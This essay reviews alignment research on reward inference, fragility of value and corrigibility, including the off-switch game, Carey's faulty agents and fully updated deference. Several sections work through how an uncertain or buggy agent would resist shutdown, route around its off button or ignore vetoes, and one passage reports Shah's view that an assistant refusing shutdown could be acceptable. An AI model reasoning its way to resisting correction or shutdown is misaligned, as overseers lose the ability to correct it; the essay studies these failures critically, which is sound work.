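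The calculation assumes that the agent hardly discounts the future. At a discount rate of 1% a year, the agent would lose 99.996% of the value by waiting a thousand years. But it would lose only 0.003% by waiting one day, which would still be worthwhile if $p$ exceeded about one in 36,000. Discounting therefore weakens Shah's argument for very long investigations, but the agent still has reason to ask people before doing something drastic.

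A more serious condition is that the agent must regard the question as open, because $p$ is its own estimate. Suppose that learning Alice minds noise would double the value the garden robot achieves. After twelve proxies, the robot's probability that she minds is below one in a million, and it no longer thinks a thousand-year investigation is worthwhile. If noise is really 10 points worse for her, two proxies are enough to have this effect. If the intended reward isn't on the robot's list, the robot assigns no value to any question whose only purpose is to discover it. An agent that investigates patiently when it knows it is uncertain may therefore still act hastily when it is confidently wrong.

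### When people can't judge the answer

Shah's calculation also depends on people reaching the correct answer within the thousand years. In the example with the plans worth +100 or −100, suppose people judge correctly with probability $q$. Asking them is then worth $100q-50$ points, which is 25 if they are right three times in four and zero if they are guessing. More time helps if they can investigate or if their errors are independent, but not if the plan depends on something none of them can understand.

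The agent also has to know how reliable people are. If it assumes they are right 90% of the time, it expects 80 points from each new plan they approve. But if they approve every plan that looks good, and bad plans look as good as the rest, the approved plans average 0. Cohen and Hutter similarly point out that a mentor may be trustworthy because she would never stumble into a complicated disaster herself, yet fail to recognise the sequence of actions that leads to one.

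People could instead ask the agent what its plan will do, since it may understand the consequences better than they do. But they would need a reason to believe its answers. Paul Christiano and colleagues posed this problem in 2021 as *eliciting latent knowledge*, which means getting a system to report what it knows even when nobody can check. Suppose Alice trains an agent to answer questions about a chemical plant by rewarding answers that match her careful assessment. The agent could learn to report what it believes about the plant, or to report what Alice would conclude from the gauges. Both methods give the same answers whenever she is right, so she can't tell from the training data which one the agent learned. They give different answers when a plan leaves the gauges normal but the plant dangerous.

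The same ambiguity affects Bayesian updating in Bengio and colleagues' 2024 work. Suppose the correct theory counts every harm that occurs, while another counts only harms that someone records. While the records are accurate, the evidence leaves the prior odds between the two theories unchanged. When people first overlook a harm, the evidence favours the wrong theory. If the correct theory gave the false record a probability of 1% and the wrong theory gave it a probability close to 100%, the odds shift towards the wrong theory by a factor of about 100. A cautious guardrail offers some protection, because with a small enough $\alpha$ it very probably keeps both theories while the records are still accurate. If the correct theory also treats tampering with the records as harm, the guardrail can block the first attempt to tamper with them.

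Another proposal is to have several AI systems debate in front of a human judge. Sornwanee (2026), in *Rational Alignments of Superintelligences via Debates*, models agents that know which of two answers is true and take turns committing to one. They mainly want the judge to pick their answer, but also care very slightly whether she is right. Suppose two agents slightly want her to be right, and the truth is slightly harder to argue for. If the first tells the truth, the second can give the false answer and win alone, so the first gives the false answer and the second does best to agree. With three such agents, all tell the truth. If the agents slightly want her to be wrong and the truth is slightly easier to argue for, two agents will both tell the truth, but three will all lie. The model is too simple to predict how real debates would go, but it suggests that a designer may need to know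 whether the truth is easy to argue for on a question she can't answer herself.

In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) propose a predictor designed to have no incentive to mislead. It approximates a Bayesian posterior over statements about the world. Its training data distinguish "someone wrote that the plant is safe" from "the plant is safe", so people can ask whether the plant is safe rather than what a person would say about it. Training never rewards a prediction for its effects. The predictor can also give reasons in ordinary language, and must assign each one a probability. A guardrail withholds an answer if releasing it would raise the log-odds of harm too much compared with abstaining.

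Here too, people chose abstention as the reference point, and they also chose to measure changes in risk in log-odds. An answer that raises the probability of harm from 1% to 2% adds 0.70 to the log-odds, while one that raises it from 40% to 50% adds only 0.41. A limit of 0.5 would block the first answer and release the second, even though the second adds ten times as many percentage points of risk.

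Bengio and colleagues argue that training is unlikely to produce a predictor that hides serious harm, because it would have to make many coordinated errors that nothing in training rewards. This argument is a promising answer to deliberate deception, but it depends on assumptions about training that they haven't yet tested in a working system. They acknowledge that the design only partly solves eliciting latent knowledge, since a network may encode beliefs that it can't express in words. Their guarantee also compares the predictor with the posterior rather than the truth, and they leave open whether that posterior would reflect the relevant hazards. More computing power would bring the predictor closer to the posterior, but it wouldn't add a hazard that was absent from the data and the prior.

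## Whether a slightly wrong reward is good enough

An agent that plans cautiously and asks good questions can still infer the wrong reward. How much this matters depends on how close the inferred reward must be to the intended one.

### Russell's 99.9%

In *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference*, Alexander suggests that an agent whose reward is only 0.1% different from people's would still have reason to resist being switched off. Russell replies that such an agent would be worth having. Even if the prior rules out the intended reward, it may include one that is 0.1% different. By this he means that people would get at least 99.9% of the utility they would have got from the intended reward. That would probably be far better than anything they could achieve unaided.

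Yudkowsky doesn't dispute that 99.9% would be a good result. But he argues that any rule anyone now knows how to state would settle on an average reward so far from human values that maximising it would destroy everything people value. So the two men disagree mainly about how close the agent's reward will end up to human values.

Russell measures the difference between two rewards by what people lose, so his conclusion follows almost directly from his definition. Designers can't observe that loss in advance. They can check whether the inferred reward includes the right things and gives sensible scores in test cases, but a reward can be nearly right in those respects and still have a terrible optimum.

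Suppose an agent divides 100 units of a resource among 100 goods, all equally important to people. Its inferred reward omits one good but is otherwise correct, so the agent divides everything equally among the other 99. The table compares two ways people might value the result.

| Allocation | Value as a sum of square roots | Value as a product |
|---|---|---|
| Intended reward (1 unit of each good) | 100 | 1 |
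| Inferred reward (1.01 units of 99 goods, none of the last) | 99.5 | 0 |
| People unaided (0.1 units of each good) | 31.6 | $10^{-100}$ |

If value is the sum of square roots, the omission loses 0.5% of the attainable value, and people are still three times better off than they would be alone. Even an agent that omitted half the goods would deliver 71%. If value is the product, the same omission from the description loses everything, and people would have been better off alone with their tiny shares.

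A large error in the reward can also be harmless. If the reward ranks the best plan first but all the others in reverse order, an agent that maximizes it will still choose the best plan, as long as that plan stays available.

The *fragility of value* is the thesis that losing even a small part of what people value could lead to a future most of them would find unacceptable. *Complexity of value*, a page on the Alignment Forum, compares this to dialling nine of a phone number's ten digits correctly, which doesn't connect you to someone 90% similar to your friend. If an agent learned every human value except novelty, it might have people replay one optimal experience forever. In the table's terms, the thesis is that human value behaves more like the product. People can live well without opera but not without oxygen, so I suspect human value contains both kinds of good.

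### When leaving something out is ruinous

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) derives conditions under which an incomplete reward does unlimited damage. In its model, people value several attributes of the world and always prefer more of each, but limited resources force trade-offs. The agent's reward includes only some of the attributes. Each attribute has a floor, the lowest value it can take.

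They show that if the agent's optimisation settles on a final state, every attribute left out of its reward is at its minimum in that state. If one were still above its minimum, the agent could reduce it a little further and use the freed resources to increase an attribute that the reward includes.

Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization*, gives an example with two attributes, happiness $x$ and beauty $y$. People value their sum, and resources impose the limit $2^x+2^y\le 20$. The best allocation is 3.32 of each, for a total of 6.64. Neth sets the floor for beauty at 0. Lowering it shows how the damage grows when the agent maximises happiness alone:

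| Floor for beauty | Happiness reached | Total value |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.25 | 4.25 |
| −10 | 4.32 | −5.68 |
| −100 | 4.32 | −95.68 |

Between the last two rows, the agent gives up 90 units of beauty for less than 0.0001 units of happiness. Its reward doesn't include beauty, so any gain in happiness justifies the trade.

In their main theorem, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that optimising any fixed, incomplete reward eventually pushes intended value below any given level, provided that an omitted attribute can fall low enough. The theorem requires *compactness*, which roughly means that changing the world far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or undesirable. Under some technical assumptions, this holds if increasing each attribute adds less and less value for the resources used. The result applies to any optimisation method that eventually maximises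 the agent's reward.

Neth objects that floors may not be low in practice. With a floor of 0, an agent that starts from 2 units of each attribute raises the total from 4 to 4.25, so people gain, though 2.40 points less than they could have. If it starts from 3 units of each, the total falls from 6 to 4.25. Neth also objects that compactness rules out any value function with a limit on how bad things can get, although incomplete rewards can clearly do harm in that case too.

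He proposes a different condition, *Actual Balance*. It holds if some omitted attribute is above its floor today and every feasible world with that attribute at its floor would be worse than the present one. Breathable air easily meets this condition, but a minor pleasure probably doesn't. When it holds, optimisation eventually leaves people worse off than when they started, even if their losses are limited. This is a better test of Russell's claim than the original theorem, because Russell compares the agent with what people achieve unaided.

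A Bayesian agent with a broad prior seldom omits an attribute entirely, but if it maximises expected reward, it will still ignore any attribute whose average weight is zero.

One remedy in this model is to hold the omitted attributes constant. An agent that starts with 3 each of happiness and beauty and keeps beauty at 3 can raise happiness to 3.58, for a total of 6.58, almost the maximum. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell acknowledge that this is hard when nobody has a list of what to hold constant. They also consider giving the agent a new reward at regular intervals, which works only if the agent lets people change its reward.

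### Rewards that pass almost every test

Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026), in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, ask whether a reward could pass a demanding test before deployment and still lead to catastrophe. They call a reward *catastrophic* if optimising it with ever greater power, whatever the method, reduces intended value to its lowest possible level.

The paper's simplest model has a finite number of states, each worth between 0 and 1. Developers guarantee that the agent's reward is wrong about no more than a given share of these states. If people consider no state perfect, a guarantee that allows even one wrong value also allows some catastrophic reward. In its example, an agent controls two railway switches, which have four possible settings. People value the best setting at 0.9 and a crash at 0. The agent crashes the trains if its reward gives the crash 1.0,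 even if it matches people's values for the other three settings.

Ten switches have 1,024 settings, so a reward with one such error is correct for about 99.9% of them. That is Russell's figure for the share of states the reward gets right, but people still lose everything. The test can be somewhat looser if people consider some states perfect, because a catastrophic reward must then be wrong about all of those states too.

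Cross and colleagues' second model has a continuous range of states, with values that vary without jumps. The developers sample states at random and guarantee that large disagreements with the intended reward are rare. However strict this guarantee is, a catastrophic reward can satisfy it. The proof takes the intended reward and adds a spike at the worst state, thin enough that randomly sampled states almost never fall within it.

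In the third model, the agent has a complete list of what people value and is guaranteed to want more of everything on it. The agent can still be wrong about how to trade one thing for another. The paper's example is a restaurant agent that values both meals served and customer satisfaction, but sacrifices satisfaction completely to serve as many meals as possible.

When the feasible states are bounded, the damage depends on the *Pareto frontier*, the states in which nothing people value can increase without something else they value decreasing. A reward that includes everything people value can lead to any point on the frontier, including the one they like least. In Neth's example with a floor of 0, the least valuable points on the frontier are worth 4.25, so no reward that values both happiness and beauty can do worse than that. With a floor of −100 for beauty, such a reward can still lead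 to a state worth −95.68, so including everything people value does not prevent a very bad outcome if the weights are badly wrong.

Adding something to the list can be as harmful as leaving something out. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) studies a reward that is correct except for a small bonus on an *instrumental goal*, something useful only as a means to another end. Suppose an agent earns 100 points for each finished job, and a job takes 100 steps, so it averages one point per step. If its reward also gives 5 points for every step it spends holding resources, it earns the most by holding them forever and never finishing a job. Reward inference could easily introduce such a bonus, because people spend much of their time pursuing instrumental goals.

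### How likely the bad cases are

Cross and colleagues prove that catastrophic rewards exist, but say this doesn't make them likely. They describe their spiked reward as not particularly natural, and expect the most natural rewards that pass a strong test to be well aligned. To estimate the risk, they would need a probability distribution over the rewards that training might produce. They consider a distribution that favors simple rewards, but its probabilities would depend on the choice of programming language, as they do for Solomonoff's prior.

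A Bayesian agent has some protection against spikes because it averages over candidate rewards. Suppose it considers 1,024 equally probable rewards for the ten switches, each correct except that it gives 1.0 to a different setting. A crash then scores about 0.001 on average, so the agent chooses the setting worth 0.9. Averaging works here because the candidates are wrong about different settings. If a bad prior or a bad model of the designer puts the same spike in every candidate, the average has it too.

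Cross and colleagues recommend designs that limit optimisation, such as the *quantilizer*, which picks at random from a top-scoring share of its options. If one of 1,024 options wrongly gets the highest score, a quantilizer that picks from the top tenth chooses it about 1% of the time, whereas an agent that maximises the score always chooses it.

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* tries to show that bad outcomes are typical by analysing how much information about the intended reward a proxy must contain to be safe. It defines performance as catastrophic if it falls below a threshold between two baselines. The higher baseline is the performance of a humanoid robot with random controls, which falls over and lies there, useless but harmless. The lower is that of a superintelligent robot maximising a random reward, which may rearrange the whole world.

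In simplified notation, the main theorem says that the agent's reward can stay above the threshold only if

$$\text{bits of information}\;\ge\;\frac{1}{p}\,D(V^\dagger\,\|\,\varepsilon)$$

where $V^\dagger$ is the threshold and $\varepsilon$ is slightly more than the average value of maximising a random reward. $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between two coin tosses with those probabilities of heads. The number $p$ is the highest probability with which a capable agent could bring about any particular outcome, averaged over the environments it might face. If $p$ is small, the designer has to specify many safe outcomes, because the agent probably can't achieve the first ones on the list.

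With a threshold of 0.5, an $\varepsilon$ of 0.01 and a $p$ of one in a million, the divergence is 2.3 bits, so the bound is 2.3 million bits. That is a manageable amount, roughly the text of a short novel. The paper's estimate for a coding agent is millions or billions of terabytes, based on the assumption that specifying one safe outcome might take terabytes. It would take that much only if safe outcomes were astronomically rare. If one outcome in a hundred were safe, specifying one would take about 7 bits.

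The theorem also assumes that the value of one outcome reveals nothing about the value of another, so learning that people dislike one future in which everyone dies doesn't help the agent judge a slightly different future in which everyone dies. A second theorem lets the agent generalise perfectly within groups of similar outcomes, but not between groups. The paper argues that the bound would remain very large, because in a deterministic world a group may be no easier to reach than the outcomes in it. I find the independence assumption the least convincing part of the argument, since people's reasons for disliking one outcome usually apply to many others.

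The theorem covers rewards that designers fix before the agent learns about its environment. It applies fairly well to an agent that infers its reward once, from one written proxy, but an agent in an assistance game keeps learning about its reward as it acts. The paper leaves open whether continual learning would avoid catastrophe.

The paper does show that a poor reward can be useful to a weaker agent. Under mild conditions, however little information the designer provides, some reward containing no more than that information lets an agent do better than one that knows nothing, if the agent optimises it to a suitable level. The paper calls this *Goldilocks' Law*. The proof doesn't give designers a way to find this level, and staying at it means giving up much of what a more capable agent could offer.

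### How wide the safety margin is

The case against fragility is that agents may learn the important things well enough to avoid disastrous errors. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, lists weaknesses she sees in the standard argument that superhuman AI threatens human survival. *Cruxes in Katja Grace's Counterarguments* summarises one, that small differences in utility functions may not be catastrophic. AI systems learn what human faces look like without ever leaving out the nose, so they may learn human values equally well.

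The comparison is encouraging about learning a reward, but less so about optimising it. A program that generates faces produces typical ones, whereas an agent that maximises a learned reward looks for whatever scores highest. A proper test of the analogy would be to search all possible images for the one that a face detector rates most face-like, then check whether it looks like a person.

Shah thinks assistance games may have very narrow safety margins. If the designer model is slightly wrong, the agent may infer a slightly wrong reward, and if value is fragile, that could be enough for an existential catastrophe. But he isn't sure it would be. A designer model would have to be badly wrong to produce a reward that permits murder, because so much evidence shows that people don't want to be murdered. If narrow margins were the only objection, he would still want a large part of the field to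 work on assistance games while others looked for approaches with wider margins.

Plentiful evidence can make up for a weak model of the designers. Suppose each relevant thing people say or do is only 1% more likely if they object to being killed than if they don't. After 10,000 independent observations, the odds favour the objection by about $10^{43}$ to 1. The agent would miss the objection only if its model treated most of this evidence as irrelevant or as pointing the other way.

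Few of the things a person does on an ordinary day noticeably affect whether humanity survives. If the agent learned only from people's physical actions, the standard formula would extract little about survival from them, and small changes to the formula could alter the conclusion. Shah agrees that Boltzmann rationality would be a poor model of muscle movements, but he expects any realistic system to learn from what people say too, and people can say that some futures would be terrible. Designers couldn't trust everything people say, but he finds it plausible that with enough work they could build a model good enough for acceptable outcomes.

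Shah's argument is strongest for the goods whose loss would be worst. People protect their lives, their children and their food supply every day and talk about them constantly, so an agent has plenty of evidence that these goods matter. It has much less evidence about things like novelty, which people rarely mention because they have never faced a future without it. An agent could therefore learn very reliably that it mustn't kill anyone and still build a future in which people are alive and safe but live the same day over and over.

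## Shutdown and correction when the inference is wrong

People who saw an agent building such a future would want to stop it. An agent far smarter than them could probably disable its off switch, so they may have to rely on it wanting to leave the switch alone. Researchers call an agent *corrigible* if it lets people correct it or shut it down even when its own design is flawed. Proponents of reward inference argue that an agent uncertain about the reward has a reason to behave this way, because a person reaching for the switch probably knows something the agent doesn't.

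### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2016) reduces the shutdown question to a single decision. A robot has a plan worth $U$ points to a human. She knows $U$, but the robot has only a probability distribution over it. The robot can carry out the plan immediately without consulting her, or switch itself off, which is worth 0. It can also announce the plan and wait for her to either let it proceed or switch it off. The robot's only aim is a good result for her.

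Suppose the plan is equally likely to be worth +10 or −8 to Alice, and she knows which. Acting at once is worth 1 point on average. If the robot waits, she approves the plan if it is good and stops it if it is bad, so the robot gets +10 half the time and 0 otherwise, an average of 5. The robot therefore gains 4 points on average by leaving the switch alone.

The paper's main theorem covers any distribution over $U$. If the human is rational, the advantage of waiting over the better of the other two options is

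$$\Delta=\min\Big\{\mathbb{E}[U\mid U>0]\Pr(U>0),\;\;\mathbb{E}[-U\mid U<0]\Pr(U<0)\Big\}$$

In the example, waiting beats switching off by 5 points and beats acting by 4, so $\Delta$ is 4. $\Delta$ is never negative, and it is positive whenever the robot gives some probability to both good and bad results. Even a robot that is 99% sure the plan is good expects 9.9 points from waiting and 9.82 from acting.

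The gain comes entirely from Alice's knowledge. If the switch shut the robot down at random half the time, waiting would be worth 0.5 points and the robot would do better to disable the switch. The theorem also assumes that the game has one round, that the robot loses no points by asking and that it can't learn $U$ in any other way. According to *The Veto Variable* (2026), the central conditions are well-founded uncertainty about the objective and a correct model of the humans it comes from.

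### Mistakes, hidden information and repeated rounds

People sometimes press the wrong button. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone shouldn't show the child a big red off switch. Suppose Alice judges plans correctly 90% of the time. If the robot thinks a plan is equally likely to be good or bad, waiting for her decision is still worth 4.1 points on average. But once the robot is more than 88% sure that the plan is good, it expects a better result from acting without her. If she is right 99% of the time, that threshold rises to 98.8%.

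For a robot whose belief about $U$ is a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, the paper derives

$$\Delta=\sigma^2\,\mathbb{E}[\pi'(U)]-|\mu|\Pr(C)$$

Here $\pi(U)$ is the probability that she lets a plan worth $U$ go ahead, $\pi'$ is how steeply that probability rises with $U$, and $C$ is the event that she overrules the robot's best guess. The term with $\sigma^2$ measures how much the robot gains from her knowledge, and the other term measures how much it would lose from her overruling if it were random. As the robot learns, $\sigma$ shrinks and the gain disappears, but the loss remains as long as she makes mistakes. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) reaches the same conclusion, that a robot has less reason to defer if it is too certain of what people want and knows that they are irrational. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch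 Game* (2017) extends the original result to arbitrary beliefs and patterns of human error.

Designers could keep the robot more uncertain than its evidence justifies, but this would make it less useful. In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, this loss grew faster when the robot had more actions to choose from. They conclude that incentives to accept oversight are probably harder to create when an AI's decisions are more complex, which is a bad sign for very capable agents.

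A capable agent is also likely to know things that people don't. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, Garber, Subramani and colleagues drop the assumption that humans know everything the AI knows. They find that private information can lead even an agent with the right goals to resist shutdown. For example, a robot that smells gas might run towards Alice's house to close the valve. Alice sees only a robot charging at her house, and the robot can predict that she will press its off switch for a reason she would reject if she knew about the gas.

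*CIRL corrigibility is fragile*, a post by Rachel Freedman and Adam Gleave, examines what happens when the game has more than one round. Suppose a robot has 100 rounds and two possible plans. It proposes one, and Alice tells it to shut down. The robot infers that this plan is bad but the other might be good, and that shutting down would waste the remaining 99 rounds, so it stays on and proposes the other plan. A third message, "wait", fixes this by letting Alice reject a plan without ending the game. The robot can then infer from a shutdown order that none of its plans are good.

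Asking also takes up people's time, so the best robot in these games sometimes acts without permission. Freedman and Gleave doubt that anyone would want an assistant that asks before picking up each mug. They observe that robots that fail the strict test usually pause or wait for more information, and are unlikely to carry out the plan the human rejected. This is a point in favour of uncertainty, though it depends on the robot being right about what the human's orders mean.

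### Carey's faulty agents

Carey keeps the uncertainty and the well-informed human but puts a bug in the agent. The agent chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky action worth $2-52\theta$, where $\theta$ is 0 or 1 with equal probability. The human knows $\theta$ and advises the agent. With probability 0.1, a sign error by the programmers makes the agent value the risky action at $2+52\theta$ instead. The table shows what happens when the human gives the best advice she can.

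| θ | Agent's reward | Probability | Action taken | Value to the human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Correct | 45% | Risky | 2 |
| 0 | Sign error | 5% | Risky | 2 |
| 1 | Correct | 45% | Safe | 1 |
| 1 | Sign error | 5% | Risky, against advice | −50 |

The last row lowers the average by 2.5 points, to −1.05. Carey then adds a button that people can press after the agent has started on the risky action, but this doesn't change the result. The faulty agent values the risky action at either 2 or 54, both more than it would get from any alternative, so it treats an order to shut down as one of the human's rare mistakes. No human policy has a positive expected value.

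The off-switch theorem doesn't apply here because it assumes that the agent's posterior is correct. Carey's agent is properly uncertain about $\theta$, but it doesn't consider that its formula might be wrong. If it did, the theorem's reasoning would apply again. Suppose the faulty agent gave a 10% probability to a sign error and assumed that people give mistaken orders 0.5% of the time. An order to shut down would raise the probability that the risky action is worth −50 to about 91%, and the agent would obey. But programmers who thought of this particular error could fix it themselves.

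Carey's alternative is to hard-code shutdown, so that the agent stops when told to, whatever it believes. The human can then order the safe action and press the button if the agent takes the risky one. She gets 1 point from a working agent and 0 from a faulty one, an average of 0.9. This works until the agent finds a route that avoids the state where the button operates. The faulty agent takes that route, and the human again loses 50 points.

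Carey considers two ways to make the agent stay within reach of the button. A large reward for shutting down makes even a working agent switch itself off, so the agent achieves nothing. *Utility indifference*, a proposal of Armstrong's, gives the agent the same reward for shutting down as it would have expected from continuing. In Carey's simple version, the agent accepts the button if avoiding it would slightly reduce its reward, but avoids it if doing so brings any small benefit, such as spare parts from the button.

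Gleave says in a comment on *CIRL corrigibility is fragile* that any method can fail if people implement it wrongly, though some are more fragile than others. He adds that, as far as he knows, the inventors of assistance games never claimed to have solved corrigibility in cases like Carey's. That is fair to them, but people need a shutdown button most when everything else has failed. Carey therefore wants a small shutdown module, simple enough to verify, that works even if the prior or the reward is badly wrong. The agent would need a slight incentive to keep the module and no incentive to remove it. Carey thinks such a system could fit within the assistance-game framework, but doesn't show how to build one.

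### Fully updated deference

Carey's agent disobeys because of a bug. Yudkowsky's institute, MIRI, argues that an uncertain agent would resist shutdown even if its code did exactly what the programmers intended. The argument, known as the *problem of fully updated deference*, has five steps:

1. An agent is unsure of its reward and believes that people know more about it.
2. If it could only act on its best guess or let people take over, it would let them take over.
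3. It can also learn what they know, by watching or asking, and then act on that knowledge with its own greater abilities.
4. Shutdown would prevent this, so the agent prefers to stay on.
5. It can foresee all this at the start, so it has a reason to protect itself while it is still uncertain.

*CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* illustrates the argument with an agent that has three theories of what people want: blue paperclips, red paperclips or yellow staples. It starts making blue paperclips, and a programmer screams and lunges for the off switch. The agent rules out blue paperclips, which leaves two theories. The table adds example values, with 100 as the best possible result.

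| Agent's choice | Value if one of the two theories is right | Value if both are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Guess now and act | 50 | 0 |
| Let people switch it off and carry on themselves | 60 | 60 |
| Stay on, find out which is right, then act | 95 | 0 |

The agent considers only the middle column, because its prior gives no probability to the other case. If it had to choose between guessing and shutting down, it would accept shutdown, as in the off-switch game. When it also has the option in the last row, it no longer accepts shutdown. In Alexander's version, the agent asks people for their favourite colour, they say red, and it kills them all and fills the universe with red paperclips.

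The argument matters only if the agent's final reward is wrong. If one of its two theories is right, staying on gives people 95 points instead of 60, so stopping it would have been a mistake. If both are wrong, people lose everything because the agent stayed on to learn. The high value of information gives an uncertain agent a reason to ask questions, and also a reason to stay on until it gets the answers.

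Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge a version of this problem. They write that a robot with other sources of information may have an incentive to disable the switch, learn what it needs and then decide. If the plan is worth +10 or −8 and Alice is right 90% of the time, waiting for her decision is worth 4.1 points, while learning the answer reliably from her emails and then acting on it is worth 5.

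The agent has much the same reason to refuse a repair to its way of learning as it has to refuse shutdown, because it judges the repair by the reward it expects to learn under its present rule. *Am I understanding the problem of fully updated deference correctly?* compares this to the way an agent that is certain of its goal opposes changes to that goal. Yudkowsky gives the example of a rule with one missing line of code, which the resulting agent wouldn't let anyone put back. He accepts that a perfect rule would produce an agent nobody needed to stop. In his view, that would solve the problem of learning human values but still leave people without a way to correct an agent that had learned the wrong ones.

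### The replies

Russell answers that staying on to observe is itself an action, so the off-switch game applies to it too. An agent that isn't certain what people would decide should announce that it plans to keep observing and let them veto this. They may have reasons to object that it doesn't know about, since it could be using scarce resources or blocking the train tracks. Russell asks what the issue would be if observing were guaranteed to be harmless, and he thinks the argument for resisting shutdown fails without that guarantee.

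Whether the agent obeys a veto depends on why it thinks the veto was given. Suppose it thinks staying on has a 1% chance of being harmful, which would lose 100 points, and otherwise gains 35 points (95 instead of 60). Alice then tells it to stop. If it assumes she gives this order 90% of the time when staying on is harmful and 10% of the time when it isn't, the probability of harm rises to 8%. The agent still expects to gain about 24 points by staying on, so it ignores her. If it instead assumes she gives the order only 0.1% of the time when staying on is harmless, the probability of harm rises to 90% and it obeys. Russell's reply therefore requires an agent that is uncertain and also has a good model of its designer.

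Russell's point about priors that rule out the truth applies to Alexander's paperclip agent. But the garden robot's prior ruled nothing out, and after ten proxies its odds against Alice minding noise were about 142,000 to 1. If the robot thinks she is 99 times as likely to shout "stop" when she minds the noise as when she doesn't, one shout reduces the odds only to about 1,400 to 1, so the robot keeps driving.

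Three shouts would be enough to change the robot's mind if it counted them as independent. So Russell is right that an agent whose prior gives no possibility zero probability can in principle be corrected. But if noise were 10 points worse for Alice instead of 3, she would have to shout 18 times, because the standard formula makes the robot more confident when her oversight is more serious. A robot that explained all the shouting as a single misunderstanding would never change its mind. Gleave describes a similar agent, so convinced that someone loves vanilla ice cream that it explains her pleas for chocolate as a bias against admitting her plain tastes.

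Shah questions whether people should want unconditional obedience. If an angry toddler wishes its parents were dead, parents who perfectly served the toddler's interests wouldn't kill themselves. Similarly, an assistant with the right candidate rewards and the right model of people would sometimes refuse to shut down, and he thinks that would be fine. *The Veto Variable* describes earlier work by Milli, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and Russell that partly supports him by showing that when people aren't perfectly rational, an agent that infers their preferences well can serve them better than one that follows every instruction.

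*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) offers a compromise in which an agent must respect shutdown requests only in specified circumstances. Unlike an earlier definition of the problem, it also lets an agent encourage people to shut it down, since its actions might otherwise lead to catastrophe. Both ideas are sensible, but someone has to specify the circumstances, and the most important is that the agent's inference has gone wrong. An agent in that position is unlikely to recognise it. Shah's defence covers only agents whose models are right, and he agrees that an assistant people can't switch off leaves less room for error.

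Both sides agree that an agent that has learned the right reward doesn't need an off switch, and that one committed to a wrong reward will resist being switched off. They disagree about whether an agent could end up with a wrong model of human values that people can no longer correct. Yudkowsky expects this to happen, while Russell doesn't because he trusts a broad prior. The garden robot example makes such errors hard to dismiss, though it doesn't settle how likely they are. Reward uncertainty protects people against errors that the agent considers possible, but a separate shutdown mechanism would still be valuable for errors that it doesn't.

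### Steering a robot with one move

An agent can be impossible to correct even when the intended goal is among those it considers possible. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* gives an example in which a person and a robot are building a shape from four blocks. They have stacked two, and each will place one more. Shape A needs both remaining blocks at the side, and shape B needs one at the side and one on top. The person wants A, but the robot's prior for A is 20%.

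Someone who wants A has to place her block at the side, while someone who wants B can start with either position. A robot that assumes she acts as though she were alone therefore gives a side placement a probability of 1 under A and one half under B. If $b$ is its prior for A, its posterior after seeing that placement is

$$\frac{2b}{1+b}$$

With $b=0.2$ this is one third, so the robot puts its block on top and completes B. If she starts on top instead, A is no longer possible. Nothing she does will get her the shape she wants. This happens whenever $b$ is below one third, however rational the robot assumes she is.

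The paper's remedy is to have the robot assume that the person chooses her move with its response in mind. If she wants B, she should start on top, because that rules out A. Suppose she expects the robot to make some mistakes, with $\beta=1$. It will place the right block 88% of the time if she starts on top but only 66% if she starts at the side, so a side placement must mean A. As the person approaches perfect rationality, the robot approaches certainty about her goal after one move, whatever nonzero prior it gave that goal.

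The proof requires each goal to have its own signal, and sending a signal must not reduce the person's reward. The person must also reason very precisely. If she expects the robot to make almost no mistakes, starting at the side is nearly as good for B as starting on top, so she has to notice a tiny difference. The paper argues that this kind of robot gives people more control over the outcome even if the model isn't accurate. But suppose 80% of people want B and don't know that their moves are signals. Half of them will start at the side, and the robot will build A for them, so it gets the shape wrong for 40% of all people. The ordinary robot gets it wrong for 20%, which is everyone who wants A.

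This is a useful result about interpretation, and achieving it takes no more computation than planning with a known goal. However, the paper demonstrates it only in the block example, where "corrigible" just means that the person can steer the robot to any goal on its list. She can't tell it that the list is wrong.

### Oversight without reward uncertainty

*The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) leaves a trained agent unchanged and adds a layer that decides when it should ask for help, rather than having the agent infer human preferences. At each step, this layer chooses to "play" or "ask", while a human chooses to "trust" or "oversee". If the choices are "ask" and "oversee", the human can replace the agent's next action or shut the agent down. Otherwise the agent does what it had planned.

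Both players receive the same reward, which includes a large penalty for unsafe actions and small penalties for asking and overseeing. Asking helps when the next action is dangerous but otherwise wastes effort. The paper proves that if any pair of policies avoids all unsafe actions, the safe pair that needs the least oversight is stable. Neither player can reduce the penalties for asking and overseeing by changing only its own policy without losing safety.

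Another theorem covers players with different rewards, as long as one shared function tracks what either player gains by changing policy and the human gets no separate benefit from being asked. Under these conditions, if the agent gains by playing instead of asking in some situation, the human doesn't lose by it. When the players' rewards differ from a common reward by at most $\kappa$ per step, the human can lose up to $4\kappa/(1-\gamma)$, where $\gamma$ is the discount factor. At $\gamma=0.99$, a difference of only 0.01 per step allows a loss of up to 4 points.

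In one experiment, Overman and Bayati trained an agent to cross a version of Lavaland without lava, then blocked its usual paths with lava in three places. The simulated human could recognise danger but didn't know the way to the goal, so her corrections were random safe moves. Over 2,500 rounds of training, the rate of unsafe actions fell from about 15% to zero. Both players ended up intervening on about 28% of steps.

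Overman and Bayati also tested 30-billion-parameter language models on tasks with ambiguous instructions, such as placing a cryptocurrency trade without knowing the amount or whether to buy or sell. One model decided when the agent should ask, and another played the human. The agent asked 99.4% of the time at risky points and 3.9% of the time at safe ones. They say that tests with real people are important future work.

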